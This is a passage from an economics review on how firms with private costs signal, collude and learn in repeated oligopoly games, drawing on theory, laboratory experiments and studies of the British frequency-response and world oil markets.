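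Outside oligopoly, some equilibria require many rounds of revelation. In Pęski's example of bargaining between a union and a firm, both sides hold out for a while at a cost, the firm reveals a little about how tough it is, and they hold out again. In *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, Cripps and Thomas find that even a slight chance that a player has a different type can abruptly change the possible payoffs if that player is far more patient than its opponent, but not if the two are equally patient.

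These theorems describe the very wide range of outcomes that firms could achieve. They rely on threats of punishment, which the Markov equilibria discussed earlier rule out. Private information alone therefore doesn't force patient firms to accept the losses from signalling through quantities. They incur those losses if they can't, or don't, reward and punish one another for past behaviour.

### Types that keep changing

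If types change, players have to keep revealing them. In *Efficiency in Games With Markovian Private Information*, Escobar and Toikka (2013) assume that players can communicate and see each other's actions. Each player's private type follows a Markov chain, so its next value depends only on its current one. The chains are independent across players, and each type can eventually turn into any other. Escobar and Toikka show that, in almost all such games, sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to any efficient payoffs that give each player more than a certain punishment level.

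The basic idea is to limit how often a player can make a favourable claim, as with the tolerated price cuts described earlier. Suppose a firm's cost is low in half of all periods in the long run. Over 1,000 periods, its rivals accept about 500 reports of low cost. If the firm falsely reports a low cost today, it has one fewer report to use when its cost really is low and extra sales are worth more to it. Costs tend to persist, so the rivals also check that the reported costs switch between high and low about as often as real ones would. The firms don't need to pay each other, which helps a cartel avoid leaving evidence.

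Permanent costs are much harder for a cartel to deal with because a firm whose cost is always high has no better time to save its reports for.

Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2015), in *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games*, relax several of these assumptions. Players may see each other's actions only imperfectly, actions may affect future types, types may be correlated, and one player's information may affect another's payoff. When players are very patient, finding equilibria with truthful reports reduces to a one-period problem in which players can make payments to each other. In the repeated game, changes in future payoffs replace these payments.

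When types are independent and affect only a player's own payoff, Hörner and colleagues find that requiring truthful reports limits how severely players can punish but has no other disadvantage for them. Players can punish more harshly if they withhold their information while doing so. This fits with Aumann and Maschler's results, since the punishers and their target have directly opposed interests and the target could exploit anything the punishers revealed.

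### Do beliefs reach the truth?

The results so far assume that players know one another's strategies and are unsure only about types. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked what happens if players don't know the strategies either. Each player in their model knows its own payoffs, starts with a belief about how the others will play, and maximizes its expected discounted payoff given that belief. The players' beliefs needn't agree.

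Kalai and Lehrer's main condition is that no player rules out anything that can actually happen. This holds if each player's belief contains "a grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Players' forecasts then eventually become accurate, and their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others.

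Even if a firm gives its rival's true strategy a probability of only 1%, standard results on Bayesian forecasting imply that its forecasts of the rival's next action will be off by 10 percentage points or more in at most about 230 periods on average, however long the game lasts.

A firm can predict what a rival will do without learning its type. If firms charge the same price whatever their costs, each can predict the other's price perfectly, even though neither learns the other's cost. Players may also stay wrong about the effects of actions they never take. For example, a firm might wrongly believe that a price cut would start a price war, and never find out because it never cuts its price.

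John Nachbar objects in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that the grain of truth is hard to reconcile with players who choose their best replies. Suppose firm 2 wants to be in the same town as firm 1, but firm 1 wants to be in a different town. Each believes that the other is following one of a list of definite rules, such as alternating between towns. If each firm's actual rule were on the other's list, both firms would eventually predict each other perfectly and each would get the location it wants in every period, which is impossible. At least one firm must therefore be using a rule that isn't on the other's list.

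Nachbar showed that this conflict arises in a large class of games whenever players consider a rich enough variety of strategies. The firms in the example could avoid it if each believed the other was tossing a coin and both were. But a firm that believes its rival is tossing a coin has no particular reason to toss one itself.

The oligopoly models avoid this problem by assuming that each firm knows what every type of rival would do in equilibrium. With a limited number of possible types, each firm also gives the true one a positive probability. Its beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, and it has to learn only which type it faces.

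### How learning can stop at a wrong belief

Even firms that know each other's strategies may never learn the truth about demand, because the prices they see depend on what they produce. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics*, give an example with two firms that have no costs and care only about current profit. The true price is $2 - Q$ plus random noise, where $Q$ is total output, but the firms think it could instead be $4 - 3Q$ plus noise.

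If the firms think the two formulas are equally likely, they expect a price of $3 - 2Q$, and each produces 0.5. At a total output of 1, both formulas give an average price of 1. The prices the firms see therefore fit both formulas equally well, and their beliefs never change.

This mistake raises each firm's profit to 0.5 per period, from the 0.44 it would earn if both knew the correct formula, because their total output is what a monopolist would choose. If the other formula were correct, each would still earn 0.5, but would earn 0.59 if both knew it. On average, knowing the formula would therefore raise each firm's profit by about 0.02.

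Wu and colleagues prove that the firms must end up either knowing the truth or at this 50–50 belief. A short calculation suggests that getting stuck at 50–50 can be likely. Suppose the firms always play the one-period equilibrium for their current belief, and prices are noisy enough for beliefs to move in small steps. If the firms initially give the correct formula a 60% chance, the odds against it are 2 to 3. Under Bayes' rule, these odds don't change on average when the formula is correct, and they must end at either zero, where the firms know the truth, or one to one, where they are stuck. The firms therefore have a two-in-three chance of getting stuck. If they start below 50%, their belief rises towards 50% and stops there. Firms that cared about the future might escape by experimenting, as described earlier.

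Learning can't get stuck in this way if the evidence doesn't depend on what firms do. In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, firms draw new costs every period from a distribution they don't know, and everyone sees all the costs afterwards. The firms may start with different beliefs and may dislike risk. The paper proves that their strategies converge to those they would use if they knew the distribution, and bounds the error after any number of periods.

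These firms ignore the future, so they have no reason to signal. Even if they looked ahead, they would gain nothing by signalling, because their rivals see the costs directly.

Whether such learning raises or lowers profits depends on the firms' initial mistake. In the earlier pricing example, each firm sells 100 units, minus its price, plus half its rival's price. Suppose costs average 20 but both firms believe they average 26. Each expects its rival to charge more than it will, so each charges 1 more than it would if it knew the true average, and earns 29.5 more. Learning the truth removes this gain. If the firms initially believe that costs average 14, each charges 1 less than it would if it knew the true average and earns 30.5 less, so learning the truth raises profits.

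## Evidence from laboratory markets and real industries

In a laboratory, experimenters assign each subject's costs and control what the others see, so they know what subjects can learn about their rivals. Researchers who study real industries usually see prices and sometimes outputs, but rarely costs and almost never firms' beliefs.

### Collusion and private costs in the laboratory

In *Cournot meets Bayes-Nash* (Argenton, Ivanova-Stenzel and Müller, 2024), the same pairs of subjects set quantities many times. When both had the same cost and knew it, they partly colluded, producing less on average than in the one-period equilibrium. When their costs differed even slightly, or when costs were private, average outputs were very close to the one-period equilibrium.

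A small cost difference was enough to end collusion even though both subjects knew about it, so collusion can fail without private information. Perhaps there is an obvious agreement only when costs are equal, which is for each firm to make half the monopoly output.

Firms can lose far more profit when collusion ends than they gain from knowing each other's costs. In the earlier example with costs of 4 or 16, the loss is about nine times the gain.

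The experiment is weaker evidence about signalling. If costs change at random every round, subjects have no reason to signal them. Even if costs persist, the effect of signalling can be hard to see in average output. In the earlier two-period example with costs of 10 or 20, signalling raises average output by only 5% but doubles the gap between the outputs of low-cost and high-cost firms.

When subjects set prices, the effect of cost differences seems to be more gradual. In *The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition*, Dugar compared three markets with different cost gaps and found that average prices were further from the one-period prediction when the gap was smaller. In *Collusion in Experimental Bertrand Duopolies with Convex Costs*, giving subjects complete information about profits did not affect how long prices took to settle, or the prices themselves when subjects had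 the same costs.

Trial and error can produce prices that look like the result of signalling. In the experiment reported in *From Imitation to Collusion*, subjects set quantities for 1,200 periods without knowing how profits depended on output, but they saw everyone's outputs and profits. Output rose to highly competitive levels within 50 periods, which imitation can explain. If firms have the same costs and the price is above cost, the firm that produces the most earns the most, so subjects who copy it expand and drive the price down. Output began to fall after about 100 periods and eventually went far below the one-period equilibrium without levelling off there.

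Bonatti and colleagues also predict low prices that rise over time when firms signal their costs, but these subjects had no private costs to signal. The two explanations also imply different final prices, because signalling alone would not reduce output below the one-period level.

### How slowly signalling emerges

Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997), in *Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, tested Milgrom and Roberts' model, in which an incumbent tries to deter entry by appearing to have low costs. Incumbents began by maximising their short-run profit, ignoring what the entrant could infer from their choices. High-cost incumbents then tried to pass for low-cost ones. When the game had no pooling equilibrium, this failed, and low-cost incumbents began to distinguish themselves. When it had both pooling and separating equilibria, the outcome depended on how subjects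 had played earlier.

Subjects therefore reached the equilibrium, but not by working it out in advance. Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997), in *Adaptive Learning vs. Equilibrium Refinements in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, studied actions that a high-cost incumbent would lose by taking, whatever the entrant did. High-cost incumbents never took these actions, but limit pricing developed faster and separation was more likely when other players could easily see that they had no reason to. The intuitive criterion predicts no such difference because it assumes that everyone sees this at once. According to *Learning in Entry Limit Pricing Games* (2008), a model in which players learn from experience and only some of them recognise these actions fits the main patterns in the data.

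This affects the earlier estimates of how much firms that set quantities lose by signalling, because those estimates rely on the intuitive criterion. Real firms may take a long time to start producing extra to prove their costs are low, or may never do so.

*Oligopoly limit-pricing in the lab* (Müller, Spiegel and Yehezkel, 2009) tested Bagwell and Ramey's prediction that two incumbents needn't distort their prices when both know something an entrant doesn't. In every round, two incumbents and an entrant had the same cost, either low or high. Entry was profitable only if the cost was low, so the incumbents wanted the entrant to think it was high. If the entrant knew the cost, the incumbents' equilibrium prices were 40 when it was low and 60 when it was high.

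An entrant that learned nothing would expect to earn 12 by entering, so it would enter if it could earn 10 by staying out, but not if it could earn 14. Pooling was therefore possible only with the payoff of 14. The table gives entry rates for the last 24 of 48 rounds, from ten sessions with 120 subjects.

| What the entrant knew | Payoff from staying out | Entry when cost was low | Entry when cost was high |
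|---|---|---|---|
| The cost | 10 | 94% | 0% |
| Only the incumbents' prices | 10 | 91% | 7% |
| The cost | 14 | 84% | 2% |
| Only the incumbents' prices | 14 | 68% | 7% |

Incumbents mostly charged 40 when their cost was low and 60 when it was high, whether or not the entrant knew the cost, as Bagwell and Ramey predicted. High-cost prices averaged close to 60 from the start. Subjects needed less time than in the experiments with one incumbent, probably because the undistorted prices already revealed the cost and neither incumbent could disguise it alone.

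However, the entrants tended to enter when the two prices were close to 40 and stay out when they were close to 60, instead of working out which incumbent had departed from its strategy, as Bagwell and Ramey assumed they would.

When potential entrants earned 14 by staying out, hiding the cost reduced profitable entry by 16 percentage points. But even those who knew the cost was low stayed out 16% of the time. Some explained afterwards that they lost less by staying out than the incumbents gained.

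Low-cost incumbents also often charged 50 instead of 40, especially when the entrant earned 14 by staying out. Müller and colleagues suggest that these incumbents may have been trying to collude, which could have misled the entrant. One subject described choosing 60 to confuse the entrant, but the other incumbent hadn't gone along with it.

### Revealing bad news and hiding good news

In *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, Jansen and Pollak (2014) studied whether subjects try to influence a rival's beliefs when doing so costs nothing. In their model, a firm may learn how strong common demand is. If it does, it can prove what it learned or stay silent, but a firm that learns nothing can't prove that it doesn't know.

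This makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose demand is equally likely to be high or low, and a firm has an 80% chance of knowing which. If it reveals only low demand, a rival that knows nothing and hears nothing puts the probability of high demand at

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.83 .$$

A firm that sets quantities can gain by hiding high demand. Because the firm doesn't always know demand, its rival can't take silence as proof that demand is high, and so produces a little less than it would if it were certain. A firm that sets prices gains by revealing high demand and hiding low demand.

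Subjects disclosed selectively in this way across seven treatments, five in which they set quantities and two in which they set prices. They revealed low demand significantly more often than high demand when setting quantities, and high demand significantly more often when setting prices. The pattern held whether one or both firms could disclose, and when one firm was more likely than the other to be informed.

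The theory allows an exception that is much harder to see. If low demand is very likely, and one firm is far less likely to be informed than its rival, the less informed firm should reveal high demand even under quantity competition. The rival probably knows demand already, so it mainly learns that the less informed firm will produce more than expected, and it cuts its own output.

Subjects therefore seem to understand which way they want a rival's beliefs to move. But signalling through output or price is harder, because a firm must give up current profit to do it.

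### The British market for frequency response

Power stations provide frequency response by letting the grid operator quickly raise or lower their output, which helps keep the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz. British stations had to supply this service at a fixed price until November 2005, when they began to choose their own prices each month. The operator, National Grid, decides which stations to use and pays each one the price it bid.

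Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), in *Just starting out*, followed the market for its first six years. The market had 130 generating units in 61 stations owned by 29 firms. The largest firm, Drax, received about 24% of the revenue. Firms could see all their rivals' past bids and how much National Grid had used each unit.

| Period | Average price per MWh | Bids that changed each month | Typical size of a change |
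|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | Rose from £3.1 to £7.2 | 40% | £1 to £3 |
| March 2007 to May 2009 | Fell to £4.8 | 30% | About £1 |
| June 2009 to October 2011 | Between £4.3 and £5.1 | 30% | About £0.5 |

Supply and demand conditions were fairly stable until mid-2009, so they can't easily explain the rise and fall in prices. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute these price changes to firms learning how rivals would bid and how strongly National Grid would respond to price. Drax's head of energy management said of the early bidding that "to some extent it was guess work, follow the price of others".

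They tested this with models in which firms expect rivals to bid much as they have in the past, estimate National Grid's price sensitivity from the data so far, and maximise current profit. From March 2007 to May 2009, the best of these models, which gave recent bids more weight than older ones, predicted bids noticeably better than a complete-information equilibrium did. After that, the equilibrium predicted bids about as well as the best learning models. The learning models could not adequately explain the first phase, when some firms seem to have been experimenting.

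Bonatti and colleagues suggest that firms learning about rivals' costs, as in their model, could also explain the early rise in prices and the later stability. They acknowledge that the model is unlikely to produce the long fall in prices after February 2007. They suggest that the fall could be random variation, or that adding a trend in demand or costs to the model could account for it.

The details of the market fit trial and error better than cost signalling. Firms had supplied the service for years and knew roughly what it cost, so they had less reason to be unsure about costs than about how rivals would bid. They competed on price, and a price-setting firm that signals its costs charges more at the start, not less. National Grid also published the bids, so signalling could have revealed lasting costs within a few months, but prices took three and a half to four years to settle. Early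 on, each firm's bids also varied more across its own units, which is easier to explain as experimentation than as cost signalling.

Some firms may also have tested whether rivals would cooperate, as in Harrington and Zhao's model. At the end of 2007, Drax raised its bid for exactly two months, which gave rivals time to see the increase and follow. None did, and Drax lowered its bid again.

Learning probably raised the firms' profits overall. Regulation required National Grid to hold a certain amount of response whatever it cost, so higher prices reduced total sales very little. The price rose to £7.2 before competition removed most of the increase, and it settled at about one and a half times its starting level. Firms therefore did best for a short time, before they had fully learned how to undercut one another.

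How well firms learn may depend on how much they have at stake. Drax hired a trader for this market in 2006, and its revenue from the market more than tripled within a year. Doraszelski and colleagues also cite Hortaçsu and Puller's study of the Texas electricity market from 2001 to 2003, in which firms with large stakes bid close to the best they could, while those with small stakes often did not.

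### Private costs in the oil market

In *Empirical Framework for Cournot Oligopoly with Private Information*, Aryal and Zincenko (2023) estimated how private costs affect the world oil market. They treated 20 producing countries as firms that set quantities, and used monthly outputs and prices from 1992 to 2019. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from the model's prediction that a country with higher costs produces less.

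Demand, shared cost changes and private costs all affect output, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Aryal and Zincenko show that the model can separate them in principle. When a country's output is at its lowest possible level, demand must be at its weakest and both shared costs and the country's own private cost at their highest. Any variation in price then comes from the other countries' private costs, which change total output and so trace out the demand curve. Once the slope of that curve is known, one can calculate the strength of demand each month and how output responds to it. In the output variation that remains, the part that all countries share identifies common cost shocks, and the rest identifies private costs.

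Few months come close to this extreme, so they assumed particular shapes for the distributions of costs and demand and chose the parameters that best fit all 336 months. They calculated that if countries knew each other's costs, average output would be 7% higher and the price 18% lower. The deadweight loss, the value lost because the market produces too little or at too high a cost, would be 16.3% lower.

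In the linear model, knowing costs doesn't change average output as long as every firm keeps producing. The 7% increase must therefore come from high-cost countries that stop producing when costs are known, which happens often in the simulations. But every country in the data produced oil every month, and a government probably wouldn't shut down its oil industry for a month after learning that other countries' costs were low.

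Aryal and Zincenko also report that countries' outputs vary three times as much when costs are private. This looks like a slip, because their estimates imply that a country responds about twice as strongly to its own cost when all costs are known. When they exclude members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, from the estimation and treat OPEC's output as given, they find that outputs vary 60% more when costs are known, and the reduction in deadweight loss is 15.1%.

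In the model, countries cannot learn about or signal their costs, because each country's private cost, apart from a time trend, is drawn independently every month. If private costs persisted, countries could have learned much about one another's costs from almost three decades of production figures. They might also have overproduced to seem efficient, and the model's estimates of their costs would then be too low.

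The study suggests a test of whether costs are private. If countries know each other's costs, a country's output is lowest only when its own cost is at its highest and all its rivals' costs are at their lowest, so its rivals' total output can then take only one value. If costs are private, rivals' total output still varies when the country's output is at its lowest. The test could show that countries don't know each other's costs, but not whether they are trying to influence what others believe.

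### Telling signalling, collusion and trial and error apart

The table compares three explanations of how firms behave when they set quantities and have lasting private costs. In the signalling column, firms are assumed to see only a noisy price. In the collusion column, they are assumed to have equal quotas regardless of their costs.

| Test | Signalling | Collusion | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
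| Output relative to the one-period equilibrium | Higher | Lower | Either |
| Sensitivity of output to a firm's own cost as the market ages | Rises, then falls in a long enough game | Stays near zero | No definite pattern |
| Output as a known last period approaches | Falls | Rises | No particular change |
| Effect of drawing new costs every period | Removes the extra output | Little | Little |
| Effect of changing rivals every period | Removes the extra output | Ends collusion | Learning continues |

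Sensitivity to cost is the most useful of these measures in a real market, where researchers can't assign costs or rivals. Bonatti and colleagues point out that it could be measured with data on individual firms' costs and outputs. A rise in sensitivity wouldn't establish signalling, because sensitivity also rises when firms learn about rivals without trying to influence them. New firms may also respond weakly to their costs until they finish building capacity. A later fall in sensitivity would be harder to explain without signalling.

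Researchers would need cost data that rivals didn't have at the time. In electricity, they often calculate a power station's costs from fuel prices and the efficiency of its equipment, but rivals can usually do the same. Confidential accounts that firms later give to a competition authority would be more useful. Experimenters can avoid the problem in a laboratory by assigning costs that last for the whole game and showing subjects only a noisy price. They could also pay subjects for accurate guesses about their rivals' costs, though asking might make subjects think about signalling when they otherwise wouldn't.

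Price competition is harder to interpret because signalling and collusion both raise prices, and in both cases prices should fall as a known last period approaches. To tell the two apart, researchers have to use more detailed patterns, such as how a beer brand's price follows its rivals' prices from the week before, or how airlines' fare cuts vary with the likelihood of entry.
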